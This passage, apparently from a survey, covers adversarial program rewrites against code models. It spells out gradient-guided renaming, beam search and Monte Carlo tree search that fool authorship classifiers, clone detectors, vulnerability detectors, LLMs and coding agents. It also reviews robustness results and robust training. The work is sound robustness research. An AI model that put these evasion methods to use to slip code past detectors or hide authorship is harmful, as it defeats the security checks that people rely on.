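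Shorter chains can reach some programs that chains of exactly four moves can't. For example, converting the loop and changing nothing else takes one move. Any extra moves would have to cancel out. No move removes an inserted line, so only on/off moves can cancel, and they do so in pairs. This program therefore always takes an odd number of moves.

Most of the 363 programs contain two or more copies of the same useless line. Only 48 contain one copy or none, because the three on/off rewrites have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 settings and the line is either absent or in one of five places (8 × 6 = 48).

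Two steps reduce the 4,096 chains to 48 programs. Removing duplicates leaves 259 programs and loses nothing, since the model would give the same answer to the same text (unless its answers vary at random). An attacker who compares each new program with those already tried avoids 3,837 queries, or 94% of them. Limiting the insertions reduces the number further, to 48, but discards distinct programs, and one with three dead lines might have fooled the model.

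Removing duplicates shrinks the search more as chains get longer. If k moves are all different and don't interfere, they give the same program in any of their k! orders, which is 120 orders for five moves and about 3.6 million for ten. In an earlier version of their study, Ramakrishnan and colleagues chose five rewrites whose order made no difference and prepared 2⁵ = 32 variants of each program, one for each subset, instead of one for each of the 3,125 ordered five-step chains. A search over structural rewrites can't always ignore order, because two orders sometimes give different programs, as the `false` example shows. Removing duplicates by comparing the finished programs is safe whether or not order matters.

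*XOXO* describes the space as a Cayley graph, a mathematical diagram for sets of reversible operations. Each point stands for the combined effect of some rewrites, and a line joins two points if a single rewrite leads from one to the other. For the three on/off rewrites of `countAbove`, the graph is a cube whose eight corners are the eight possible programs. A chain is a walk along the edges, and two chains are duplicates if they end at the same corner.

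This picture holds only if every rewrite is exactly reversible and always available. *XOXO* uses it only for identifier replacements, which nearly meet these conditions, and its search skips any replacement that conflicts with earlier ones. The structural rules described above often don't meet them. For example, CloneGen's loop conversions don't restore the original loop, and inserting a branch can remove the site where a swap would apply.

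### Names and strings multiply the space

The counts so far leave out the words that fill the holes in a sketch. A single rewrite that renames all n arguments of a method using a vocabulary V has about |V|ⁿ possible results, so the space is exponential in the number of arguments even when k = 1. For `countAbove`, which has two arguments, a vocabulary of 10,000 names gives almost 100 million possible renamings, excluding the 10,000 in which both arguments get the same name.

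Ramakrishnan and colleagues limited this growth by configuring their rewrites to leave at most one hole each. With the same vocabulary, seven of their rewrites have 10,000 versions each and unrolling has one, so each step has 70,001 options. That still allows about 1.7 × 10²⁴ chains of five steps. There are only 32,768 ways to choose the five rewrites, so nearly all of that total comes from the choice of words.

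There are more possible word choices than chains of rewrites, but the words are often easier to choose because an attacker who can see inside the model can use gradients to pick them. No gradient guides the choice among the 32,768 chains, and in a black-box attack the attacker has none for the words either. Even with only renaming and unused declarations, Yefet and colleagues describe the space of equivalent programs as exponentially large and say that exploring it exhaustively would take too much computation.

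### A proof that the general problem is hard

The size of the space doesn't prove that finding the best chain is difficult, because a huge space can still be easy to search, as a sorted telephone directory is. Ramakrishnan and colleagues prove separately that the k-step adversary's problem is PSPACE-hard.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. A problem is PSPACE-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE. Most computer scientists believe that no PSPACE-hard problem has a fast method, but nobody has proved it.

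The proof starts from the problem of deciding, given several finite automata, whether there is a word that all of them accept. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states. It reads a word one letter at a time, moves from state to state according to a table, and accepts the word if it finishes in an accepting state. Dexter Kozen showed in 1977 that the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is both in PSPACE and PSPACE-hard.

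Ramakrishnan and colleagues turn this into an adversary's problem with one artificial rewrite, the identity rewrite, and a 0-1 loss.

1. Take any program and add a string that nothing uses. The string records the current state of every automaton, beginning with their starting states.
2. The artificial rewrite takes a letter as its parameter and updates the string to the states that the automata reach after reading that letter. Nothing uses the string, so the program's behaviour stays the same.
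3. The loss is 1 if every recorded state is an accepting state, and 0 otherwise.
4. Set k to nᵐ, where m is the number of automata and n is the largest number of states in any of them.

A chain now spells out a word, with identity rewrites filling any unused steps. The loss reaches 1 exactly when all the automata accept that word.

A chain length of nᵐ is always sufficient because the automata can be in at most nᵐ combinations of states. If a word takes them through the same combination twice, the adversary can cut out the letters in between and the automata will still end in the same states. The shortest word that all of them accept therefore has fewer than nᵐ letters, so a fast method for finding the adversary's maximum would also solve the automata problem quickly.

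### What the proof leaves open

The chains in this construction can be very long. For example, suppose five automata count letters in cycles of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, and each accepts a word only if the count ends on the last step of its cycle. Together they have just 28 states, but the shortest word that all five accept has 2,309 letters, one fewer than 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11. The bound nᵐ gives a chain length of 11⁵ = 161,051. In their experiments, Ramakrishnan and colleagues use chains of at most five steps.

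The proof doesn't apply when k is small and fixed. An attacker with s possible moves at each step can try all sᵏ chains, and for k = 5 this number grows only as the fifth power of s. That can still be far too many queries, but this practical obstacle is different in kind from the one in the theorem.

The rewrite is also unlike any that attackers use, such as converting a loop or swapping two statements. It carries out a computation, stores the result in the program and reads it back at the next step. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a fast method exists for the rewrites that tools apply.

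The loss is also artificial. It is 1 for every chain that spells a successful word and 0 for all others, so a searcher learns nothing from a near miss. In the constructed problem, finding any chain that fools the model is as hard as finding the worst one, because all successful chains have the same loss. Real code models often return a confidence score, which an attacker can use to detect a near miss. An attacker who sees only the final label is closer to the situation in the proof.

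## Enumerating and randomly sampling chains of k steps

The most direct attack is to list every chain of rewrites, run the target model on each resulting program and keep the program on which the model performs worst. Ramakrishnan and colleagues do this for chains of one step, but for chains of five steps they try only a small random sample. Researchers still test large language models and coding agents on random samples of rewritten programs, so it matters which failures they can find this way and which they are likely to miss.

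### The sketch-and-fill attack

The attack has four steps.

1. List the chains of k rewrites from the fixed set T.
2. Apply each chain to the program, which gives one sketch per chain.
3. Fill the holes in each sketch with names or strings.
4. Run the model on every completed program and keep the one with the highest loss.

T contains eight rewrites. Three of them rename a local variable, a parameter or a field. The others insert a dead block, insert a print statement, wrap the method in `try`/`catch`, replace `true` or `false`, and unroll a `while` loop. Renaming `count` in `countAbove` gives this sketch of the method's body:

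```java
int HOLE = 0;
int n = values.length;
// the loop, ending with HOLE += hit;
return HOLE;
```

The same name has to go into every copy of the hole, or the method won't compile.

The simplest way to fill a hole is to pick a word from the model's vocabulary at random. An attacker who can see inside the model can use a gradient instead, as in the renaming attack of Yefet and colleagues. The model can't read an empty hole, so the attack first puts a stand-in word there. If g(v) is the gradient's entry for word v and g(s) the entry for the stand-in, replacing the stand-in with v should change the loss by about

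g(v) − g(s).

The second term is the same for every v, so the attack takes the word with the largest g(v). One calculation covers every word and every hole in the sketch, while testing 10,000 words one at a time would take 10,000 model runs per hole.

The formula is a linear estimate from a single point, so it can be wrong, especially when a chain leaves several holes whose words affect each other. Ramakrishnan and colleagues take only one gradient step and don't refine the choice. A bad guess does limited harm because the attack chooses among the finished programs by their actual loss.

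### One step compared with five

For k = 1 there are eight chains, so the attack can try them all on every method. For k = 5 there are 32,768, which is too many to try on every method, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues drew ten at random, or 0.03% of the total. They also tested samples of up to 50 chains, or 0.15%.

They ran the attacks on two kinds of model that predict method names, using four datasets of Java and Python methods. One was their sequence model, a recurrent network that updates an internal summary after each word fragment. The other was code2seq, which reads paths through the syntax tree.

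The score is F1, which compares the words in the predicted name with those in the real one. If a model predicts `countItemsAbove` for `countAbove`, two of the three predicted words are right (a precision of 2/3), and the prediction includes both words of the real name (a recall of 1). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.8, or 80 on a scale of 100.

On the Java methods from CodeSearchNet, the sequence model scored 32.3 before any attack. With gradient filling, the score fell to 17.2 for one-step chains and 9.8 for five-step chains. The first step therefore accounts for about two thirds of the total drop.

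The two attacks test nearly the same number of programs per method, eight for k = 1 and ten for k = 5, so the extra damage at k = 5 must come mainly from applying several rewrites to each program rather than from a much larger search. The score of 9.8 is not necessarily the worst possible, because the k = 5 attack tests only ten of the 32,768 chains per method. A search that included those ten and others would do at least as much damage and could do more.

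The choice of words mattered about as much as the number of steps. Gradient filling with one-step chains often did more damage than random filling with five-step chains. The fall from 17.2 to 9.8 therefore may not be an effect of program structure, because seven of the eight rewrites also introduce a name or a string, and a longer chain has more holes to fill by gradient.

### The chance that a sample contains a working chain

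Suppose that a share p of all chains fools the model on a given program. A random chain fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent random chains all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one that works is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The size of p depends on how specific the chain has to be. Suppose there are eight rewrites, each chain has five steps, and a chain works whenever it contains certain rewrites in a certain order, whatever the other steps are. The table gives the results for a sample of ten chains and the sample size needed for a 95% chance of success.

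| Rewrites needed, in order | Chains that work | Share p | Chance with 10 samples | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,961 | 48.7% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 2 | 3,956 | 12.1% | 72.4% | 24 |
| 3 | 526 | 1.6% | 14.9% | 186 |
| 4 | 36 | 0.11% | 1.1% | 2,726 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.003% | 0.03% | about 98,000 |

If a single rewrite is enough to fool the model, ten random samples almost always include it, because nearly half of all five-step chains contain it. If the model fails only after three particular rewrites in order, ten samples usually miss. In the last row, random sampling needs more draws than there are chains, because it can draw the same chain twice. Trying each of the 32,768 chains once would take fewer tries and be certain to succeed.

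The formula also limits what an evaluator can conclude from a failed attack. If ten random chains all fail, p could still be as high as 26%, since at that value all ten would fail about one time in twenty. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1% of chains work, an evaluator needs about 300 failures in a row.

### Average-case and worst-case robustness

Averaging the model's results over the random variants estimates average-case robustness, which is how well the model does on a rewritten program drawn at random. Researchers can also use the same variants to try to measure worst-case robustness, by counting a program as a failure if any of its variants fools the model.

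Suppose that a vulnerability detector is right on 1,000 functions. On 600 of them no chain fools it, on 300 of them 5% of chains do, and on the remaining 100 half of all chains do. The detector's accuracy on random variants is

(600 + 300 × 0.95 + 100 × 0.5) / 1,000 = 93.5%.

The detector's worst-case accuracy is 60%, because at least one chain fools it on 400 of the 1,000 functions. An attacker who tries ten random chains per function fools it on about 220 functions, reducing its accuracy to 78%. With 50 chains per function, accuracy falls to about 62%. As the number of sampled chains grows, the measured accuracy falls toward the worst case, and the remaining gap comes from functions where working chains are rare.

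Both numbers are valid, but they are useful for different purposes. A team that wants to know how its detector will handle ordinary differences in coding style needs the average, provided that the random rewrites resemble those differences. Someone who expects an attacker to submit code needs the worst case, because the attacker will choose which variant to submit.

### Training against one-step chains

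The same distinction applies to making models more robust. One common method, data augmentation, adds randomly rewritten programs to the training data. The other, robust training, looks for the worst variant of each program and trains on that. In the notation of the k-step adversary, robust training chooses the weights w to

minimise the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over q of L(w, q(x), y) ].

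Data augmentation replaces the inner maximum with a random q. Robust training takes more computation because the worst variant depends on the current weights, which change throughout training. The sketches do not depend on the weights, so they need preparing only once, but training still has to fill and compare them again as the model learns. For five-step chains, that would mean filling and comparing tens of thousands of sketches for each method.

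Ramakrishnan and colleagues avoided the extra computation by training only against one-step chains, then tested against five-step chains. On CodeSearchNet Java, the sequence model trained this way scored 37.8 on unchanged methods and 29.7 under the five-step gradient attack, a drop of 8.1 points. The ordinary model dropped 22.5 points, from 32.3 to 9.8.

The higher score on unchanged methods is a welcome surprise, since training for robustness often lowers ordinary accuracy. The rewritten methods may have worked as extra training data. The figure of 29.7, however, could overstate the model's worst-case score, because the test again used only ten chains per method. This is particularly likely if training removed the common failures and left the rare ones, which a small sample tends to miss. The test chains also came from the same eight rewrites as the training variants.

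The published version of the study, which appeared in 2022 with Henkel as first author, keeps the adversary and the training method. Ramakrishnan and colleagues report that robust training beat data augmentation in every evaluation they ran. They also found code2seq harder to make robust than the simpler sequence model, although code2seq was then among the best models of code. In new experiments, robust models did better on code from sources absent from the training data, but were not clearly better when tested on a different programming language.

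### Output prediction by large language models

Those models were small networks trained for a single task. Large language models can predict what a program returns for a given input, which is harder and tests more directly whether the model follows the code. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (April 2026) tested 14 models on CruxEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, before and after four structural rewrites: swapping the operands of an expression, exchanging the branches of a condition, converting between `for` and `while` loops, and inserting dead code. The researchers ran each rewritten function on its original input to check that the output was unchanged.

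| Model | Original functions | After structural rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.24% | 95.79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.24% | 76.40% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.20% | 87.92% |
| Nemotron 14B | 68.63% | 57.87% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 66.13% | 61.66% |
| DeepSeek R1 1.5B | 40.00% | 40.45% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 22.50% | 27.53% |

Accuracy fell for 11 of the 14 models, and for six of these the drop was too large to attribute to chance. The top two models started level, but Gemini 3 Pro lost about 3 points and GPT-5.2 lost 23.

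It's hard to tell how much of the GPT-5.2 result comes from the rewrites themselves. The model's accuracy also dropped to 79.61% when the researchers changed only the inputs. When they changed only the prompt, asking the model to keep track of types and exceptions, its accuracy fell from 99.12% to 76.17%. Its near-perfect score seems to depend on the benchmark's exact form, and almost any change lowers it by about 20 points.

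All the accuracies in the table are averages over variants. If every function had one variant for each of the four rewrites, Gemini's error rate of 4.21% could come from the same 4.21% of functions failing every time, or from different functions failing under each rewrite. In the second case, nearly 17% of functions would have at least one variant that fools Gemini, so its worst-case accuracy would be about 83%.

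The input tests show how large this gap can be. The researchers gave each function ten new inputs and counted how often a model predicted every output correctly. GPT-5 Nano was right on 96.61% of the new inputs, but got all of them right for only 82.75% of functions. GPT-5.2 was right on 79.61% of the inputs and on all inputs for 56.14% of functions. Gemini 3 Pro dropped much less, from 99.36% to 97.16%. These tests change the inputs rather than the code, but a search over rewrites exploits the same unevenness.

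The researchers tested rewritten code and changed inputs separately, leaving the combination to later work. They expect combining the two to lower accuracy further.

### Random variants for coding agents

*A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta et al., 2026) tested coding agents on 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro. In both benchmarks, the agent receives a real repository and a description of a problem, and must write a fix that passes the project's tests.

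Their sampler builds each variant of a repository by drawing three rewrites at random from a set of 14, which includes loop conversion, loop unrolling, branch exchange, `try`/`except` wrapping, dead code and renaming. For each rewrite, it picks a random share of the source files and changes 70% of the places in them where the rewrite applies. It always includes the files that the reference solution edits, so that the agent can't avoid the rewritten code by working elsewhere. It never changes the test files and gets no feedback from the agent.

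Each variant is a chain of three steps if a step is one kind of rewrite, but it can involve thousands of individual edits. The rewrites touch a median of about 7% of the source lines on SWE-bench Verified and 8% on SWE-bench Pro, not counting added lines. There are 364 ways to choose three rewrites from 14, and each task gets only 20 variants, so most combinations never occur on a given task.

If one edit in 10,000 broke the program, about 18% of variants with 2,000 edits would be broken. Mahmud and colleagues checked each rewrite by applying it everywhere it fits in three projects and running their test suites, which contain almost 43,000 tests. No test changed its result. They didn't rerun the tests on the combined variants, but they argue that if every rewrite preserves behaviour, so does any sequence of them. This is correct for rewrites that are safe on every program, but they tested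 each rewrite only on the original code, and one rewrite can produce code that another was never tested on.

The agents used Qwen 3.6-27B, Claude Opus 4.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5. Each model ran in two agent frameworks, which carry out the model's commands and return the results. Mini-SWE agent gives the model little more than a command line, while OpenCode adds tools for searching and editing and can delegate parts of the job to other agents. With two benchmarks, this makes 16 configurations. For every task in each configuration, Mahmud and colleagues ran the agent 20 times on the original repository and once on each of the 20 variants, about 17,000 runs in all.

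The share of runs that solved the task fell in 13 of the 16 configurations. Most of the drops were small, and six were statistically significant. The largest was 6.7 percentage points, for Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro. The same model and framework lost only 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, where Qwen lost 0.2 points in mini-SWE agent and 5.5 in OpenCode. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the combination of model, framework and code, and that a ranking of models in one setting does not carry over to another.

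The agents often reached the right answer, but at a higher cost. On SWE-bench Verified, successful runs cost 4.0% to 22.9% more on rewritten repositories, depending on the configuration. On SWE-bench Pro, costs rose by 8.8% to 12.6% in OpenCode and hardly at all in mini-SWE agent.

Some of the extra difficulty came from two of the 14 rewrites, the decoys, which insert a useless string or method named after a term in the problem description. About 40% of variants include at least one decoy. In one run, Opus searched the repository for a word from the description and got back many useless strings. When a variant contained too many decoys, the agents often noticed and used the version history to restore the original code, so Mahmud and colleagues limited the number.

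### Why a failed run may not be the rewrite's fault

An agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next without any change to the code. One failure therefore doesn't prove that a variant works as an attack, and the simple sampling formula no longer holds. If an agent solves a task 85% of the time, the chance of at least one failure in 20 runs on the unchanged repository is 1 − 0.85²⁰, or about 96%. An attacker who tried one run on each of 20 variants and kept any that the agent failed on would nearly always find an apparent attack, even if the rewrites had no effect.

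Mahmud and colleagues avoid this by estimating the average over variants, and they work out how best to spend a fixed number of runs. Let R be the total number of runs on variants of a task and K the number of runs per variant, so that there are R/K variants. Let σ² be the variance of the agent's success rate from one variant to another, and ν the average variance of a single run on a fixed variant. The variance of the estimated average is then

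(Kσ² + ν) / R.

This is smallest at K = 1, so every run should use a new variant. If the agent solves half of the variants 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, σ² is 0.04 and ν is 0.17. Twenty variants with one run each then give a standard error of about 10 percentage points, while four variants with five runs each give about 14.

Running each variant once is the best design for estimating the average effect, but it cannot distinguish a damaging variant from an unlucky run, so a search for the worst variant would have to repeat its runs. Even for whole tasks, with 20 runs on each side of the comparison, only differences of about 25 points or more are detectable. Of the 432 combinations of task and configuration, 14 showed a significant difference, and one task got easier by 55 points after rewriting. The test can give false positives in up to one case in twenty, so these results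 are not a firm basis for calling any single task fragile.

Mahmud and colleagues treat their numbers as a lower bound on the damage, because an attacker who used feedback from the agent could only do more. This holds for the true averages, since the most damaging variant of a task is at least as damaging as the average one. No one yet knows how much more damage a guided search would do.

### Composing rewrites that a language model invented

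A guided search can extend only the chains that show promise. Hooda and colleagues do this with beam search, using 20 Python rewrites generated by a language model in their system, Auto-SPT. They try to make clone detectors treat a program and its rewritten version as unrelated. The distance between the two runs from 0 for clones to 1 for non-clones.

The search starts by applying all 20 rewrites to the original program. It throws away results that don't parse or that fail the unit tests, and keeps the five programs that the detector places farthest from the original. It then applies all 20 rewrites to each of those five and continues this way for ten rounds in total. The search generates at most 920 candidates per program, compared with about 10 trillion possible ordered chains of ten steps. At the 0.04 seconds per candidate that Hooda and colleagues report for one detector, it takes well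 under a minute.

They ran the same search with four sets of rewrites. The first set has four familiar rewrites (renaming, loop conversion and two changes to conditions) in the versions from ReCode, a 2022 benchmark by Wang and colleagues. The second has the same four in versions written by the language model. The third has five different implementations of each of the four, and the last has the 20 invented rewrites. The table gives the average distance the search reached.

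| Clone detector | 4 familiar rewrites, ReCode | 4 familiar rewrites, Auto-SPT | 4 familiar rewrites, 5 versions each | 20 invented rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.243 | 0.514 | 0.533 | 0.947 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.092 | 0.115 | 0.147 | 0.721 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.285 | 0.292 | 0.390 | 0.803 |
| Arctic Embed | 0.067 | 0.097 | 0.194 | 0.929 |

The last two columns both show sets of 20 rewrites, which allow the same number of chains, but the invented rewrites do far more damage. The number of chains is therefore a poor guide to how much damage a set of rewrites can do. For example, including five ways of converting a loop adds many chains but few new kinds of program.

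Hooda and colleagues measure this with a ratio they call diversity. They take the largest distance between any two programs that k steps can reach, and divide it by the average largest distance when one rewrite is removed from the set. If the largest distance is 0.9 with the full set and averages 0.6 with one rewrite removed, the diversity is 1.5. A value near 1 means that removing a single rewrite barely changes the largest distance on average. Adding more versions of the four familiar rewrites quickly lowered the diversity, while the invented set stayed diverse as it grew to all 20 rewrites.

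Few programmers would write by hand the kind of code produced by invented rewrites such as "Circular Buffer State Threading with Modular Iteration". The results are therefore evidence more about deliberate obfuscation than about ordinary differences in style. The search was also limited, so a more damaging chain than the ones it found may exist.

Hooda and colleagues also retrained CodeBERT with data augmentation, applying one randomly chosen rewrite, a chain of one step, to about half of the training examples. Training on the ReCode versions of the four familiar rewrites helped mainly against those versions. Training on the Auto-SPT versions helped against both sets of versions, but only slightly against the invented rewrites. Training on short chains may therefore prepare a model for longer chains of the same rewrites, as Ramakrishnan and colleagues found, but leave it vulnerable to rewrites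 it has never seen.

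## Monte Carlo tree search over rewrites

The beam search of Hooda and colleagues can discard a rewrite that only helps when another rewrite follows it. Monte Carlo tree search instead evaluates a rewrite by trying random chains that begin with it. The method is best known from AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. Quiring and colleagues adapted it in 2019 to attack classifiers that predict who wrote a program.

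The classifier returns a score for every programmer it was trained to recognize and predicts the one with the highest score. The search uses these scores to push the classifier toward either any wrong name (an untargeted attack) or a particular programmer's name (a targeted attack).

### The four steps of a pass

The search builds a tree whose nodes are versions of the program and whose edges are rewrites. The original program is the root. Each iteration adds nodes in four steps.

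1. Selection. Starting at the root, the search moves from node to child according to a rule described below. It stops at the first child it has never stopped at before, or at a node without children. On the first pass the root has no children, so the search stops there.
2. Simulation. From the selected node, the search draws k different random chains of at most five rewrites. It applies each chain in full and queries the classifier once, on the program at the end.
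3. Expansion. The search adds a node for every step of every chain. Chains that begin with the same rewrites share nodes for as long as they agree.
4. Backpropagation. The score of each chain goes to its last node and to every node above it, up to the root. Each of these nodes stores the score and adds one to its visit count.

The classifier can score any program, so even short chains of rewrites give useful feedback. In Go, by contrast, the search often has to play random moves to the end of the game to determine the winner. Quiring and colleagues also evaluate a batch of paths in parallel to save time, whereas the usual algorithm evaluates one path per pass.

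Each node in the tree represents a sequence of rewrites, not the text of the resulting program. Two chains that reach the same program by applying rewrites in different orders end at different nodes with separate statistics, and the search repeats the same query unless the attacker stores past answers.

### The selection rule

Selection has to divide queries between branches that have scored well and branches that the search has hardly tried. A common solution is a formula called UCT (upper confidence bounds for trees). It gives each child the value

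average score + c × √(ln n / m),

where n is the parent's visit count, m is the child's, and c is a constant that the user sets. The second term is large for rarely visited children and shrinks as their visits accumulate. *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), an earlier attack on image classifiers, uses this kind of bound. Its search is guaranteed to converge on the best attack once it has explored the whole tree, but no attacker could do that with chains of rewrites for a program of ordinary size.

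Quiring and colleagues don't calculate the formula. They approximate it by alternating between three simple rules from one pass to the next:

- choose the child with the highest average score;
- choose the child with the lowest visit count;
- choose the child whose scores have the highest standard deviation.

The first rule exploits what the search has learned, and the second makes it explore other rewrites. The third favours rewrites whose results vary widely depending on which rewrites follow. This helps find combinations, since a wide spread means that some continuations did much better than others.

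### Committing to a rewrite

After N passes, the attack commits to the rewrite that leads to the root's child with the highest average score. That child becomes the new root, and another N passes start from there. The attack stops when it fools the classifier, reaches a fixed number of these moves, or makes several moves in a row without improvement.

Each move uses up to N × k queries, one for each random chain. Quiring and colleagues give no values for N, k or the maximum number of moves.

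### One iteration on the running example

Suppose a classifier has to decide whether Alice or Bob wrote `countAbove`. Alice wrote it, and the classifier gives Bob a score of 0.10. The attack succeeds if Bob's score rises above 0.50. All scores in this example are invented.

The attacker has four rewrites: swapping the two initialisations, inverting the condition, converting the `for` loop to a `while` loop, and unrolling a `while` loop. Unrolling has no site in the original program. On the first pass the search selects the root and draws five random chains:

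| Chain | Bob's score |
|---|---|
| Swap | 0.14 |
| Swap, invert | 0.16 |
| Invert | 0.12 |
| Convert | 0.10 |
| Convert, unroll | 0.40 |

Expansion adds five nodes, three of them directly below the root. Backpropagation then gives those three the following statistics:

| First rewrite | Stored scores | Visits | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | 0.14, 0.16 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
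| Invert | 0.12 | 1 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Convert | 0.10, 0.40 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Converting the loop left Bob's score at 0.10, so an attacker who compared single rewrites would choose the swap. But the conversion has the highest average, because its average also includes the score of 0.40 from the chain that went on to unroll the loop. If N is 1, the attack now commits to the conversion.

With a larger N, the next pass would depend on the selection rule. The highest average and the highest standard deviation both select the program with the converted loop, while the lowest visit count selects the one with the inverted condition. UCT would choose between them with a single calculation. The root has five visits, so the converted program scores 0.25 + 0.90c and the inverted one scores 0.12 + 1.27c. UCT would select the inverted program if c is above about 0.35 and the converted one if c is lower.

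Suppose the attack commits to the conversion, and the next pass tries unrolling followed by the swap, which raises Bob's score to 0.53. The attack stops there with a chain of three rewrites, the first of which had no effect on its own.

Averages can also hide a good combination. If ten chains had begun with the conversion, and nine of them had scored 0.10 and one 0.40, the average would be 0.13. The attack would then have committed to the swap, which averaged 0.15. It would lose little here, because it can still convert the loop on the next move. It loses more when the chosen rewrite removes a site that the better chain needs.

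The search also has to draw a good combination before it can learn from it. With 36 equally likely rewrites, a random chain of five contains two particular rewrites in the right order about 0.73% of the time. About 410 such chains give a 95% chance of drawing the pair at least once. If neither rewrite has any effect without the other, the scores can't guide the search to the pair any sooner.

### Results from 2019

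Quiring and colleagues tested the attack on 1,632 C++ files from the 2017 Google Code Jam programming contest. The files were 204 programmers' solutions to the same eight problems. The researchers trained the classifiers on solutions to seven problems and tested them on identifying who wrote each solution to the eighth, repeating this with each problem as the test.

The attack targeted two classifiers that identify a program's author. A random forest using features of the program's words and syntax tree was right 90.4% of the time, and an LSTM using only features of the words was right 88.4% of the time. The attack used a set of 36 rewrites, some of which change names, type definitions or library calls but not control flow.

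The untargeted attack succeeded on 99.2% of the programs that the random forest had attributed correctly and 99.1% of those the LSTM had, which cut the accuracy of both models to about 1%. Most successful attacks added, removed or changed fewer than five lines, in files that averaged 74 lines. Fifteen students and professional computer scientists tried to tell rewritten files from originals and were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

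Small edits to a program's text could greatly change the classifier's input. For most programs, the attack changed about half of the random forest's features. Quiring and colleagues attribute this mainly to a weighting scheme that spreads a small edit over many features. In a second group of programs, a few edits, such as extra `include` lines, which load libraries, were often enough to fool the random forest. The 99% success rate is therefore weak evidence that long chains were necessary.

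Targeted attacks were harder. The goal was to make solutions by each of 20 randomly chosen programmers look like the work of each of the others. When the attacker had two other files by the target programmer from which to copy names and habits, the attack succeeded in 77.3% of attempts against the random forest and 81.3% against the LSTM. Without those files, it succeeded in 71.2% against the random forest and 69.1% against the LSTM.

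One successful four-step chain introduced a new name for the type `double`, converted a `for` loop to a `while` loop, moved a variable's declaration out of a loop header, and replaced C++ output with `printf`. The target programmer tended to write `while` loops and use `printf`, but the attack had no access to that programmer's solution to the same problem.

These results are for classifiers from 2019 or earlier, each trained on seven short contest solutions per programmer. They show that tree search can find effective chains, but they are not evidence about the language models that have since replaced such classifiers in much of the research.

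### Tree search since 2023

No published study appears to have run Monte Carlo tree search directly against a transformer that takes source code as input. Transformers are the type of neural network behind CodeBERT and today's large language models. Later work has repeated the 2019 attack, tested its rewritten programs on newer models, or used the search on compiled programs.

*Untargeted Code Authorship Evasion with Seq2Seq Transformation* (2023) reran the 2019 attack on 320 programs from the same contest. The run took 11,500 minutes on one workstation, or about 36 minutes per program. Eight of the rewritten programs (2.5%) no longer behaved like the originals, whereas Quiring and colleagues had found no such failures in their tests.

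The researchers then fine-tuned StructCoder, a language model that translates between Java and C, to imitate the search, using pairs of programs from the tree search. The trained model rewrote 320 programs in 58 minutes, about 11 seconds each. It fooled the LSTM-based classifier 95.8% of the time and the random forest 88.7% of the time, but only 85% of its programs were valid. The researchers report a 68% saving in processing time, including 3,600 minutes of training. They do not appear to count the tree search that produced the training pairs, so the saving is only clear for an attacker who already has those pairs or wants to rewrite many more programs.

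*I Can Find You in Seconds!* (2025) provides the only figures for large language models. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro had to classify pairs of C++ programs by whether the same person wrote both. In half of the attacked pairs, one author wrote both programs, and tree search had rewritten one to look like someone else's work. In the other half, the programs had different authors, and tree search had rewritten one to imitate the other author's style. The table shows how many of 100 pairs of each kind the models classified correctly, with a short prompt and with one that listed many features of coding style.

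| Model and prompt | Same author, ordinary code | Same author, one program disguised | Different authors, ordinary code | Different authors, one imitating the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, short | 84 | 32 | 92 | 88 |
| GPT-4o, long | 94 | 56 | 76 | 75 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, short | 67 | 17 | 96 | 96 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, long | 89 | 32 | 84 | 88 |

Disguising an author's code often worked, but imitating another author's rarely did. The best combined accuracy on the two tasks was 65.5%, for GPT-4o with the long prompt, and the researchers conclude that large language models seem to resist these attacks better than older classifiers. That conclusion is generous, since always answering "different authors" would score 50%. Even in this best case, GPT-4o missed 44 of the 100 disguised pairs, and a warning in the prompt that some code might be altered reduced the misses only to 41.

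The rewritten programs came from the 2019 attack, whose search chose chains to fool the older classifiers, without feedback from GPT-4o or Gemini. A search that queried these models directly might fool them more often. The ordinary and attacked pairs were separate samples, so the table doesn't measure how rewriting affects the same programs. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

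*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) uses tree search to attack classifiers that detect Windows malware. The attack edits compiled programs, so its rewrites differ from those used against code models, but it also builds a chain one move at a time. Its success rate rose quickly with the number of search passes per move, then levelled off. Allowing longer chains made almost no difference, because one or two rewrites were usually enough.

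Other recent attacks on code models have used simpler methods. *XOXO*, for example, searches greedily. In *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 rewrites programs according to fixed instructions, with no tree search, and the smallest models tested, such as CodeBERT, were harder to fool than the larger UniXcoder and DeepSeek-Coder. Researchers often combine tree search with language models for code, but for other purposes. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes systems that use it to write programs, repair them and judge whether they are correct.

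### What tree search needs from the target

The first requirement is a numeric score from the classifier. Suppose the classifier only names an author, and the attack counts a success as 1 and a failure as 0. Until the first success, every node has an average and standard deviation of 0, so only the visit counts differ. The search then spreads its queries across the tree much as random sampling would.

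The search can still work when the classifier returns only a label. The malware attack in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* did almost as well in most of its tests under that restriction, probably because it needed so few rewrites that random chains often succeeded. A model that fails only after a specific combination of four or five rewrites would be much harder to attack with labels alone.

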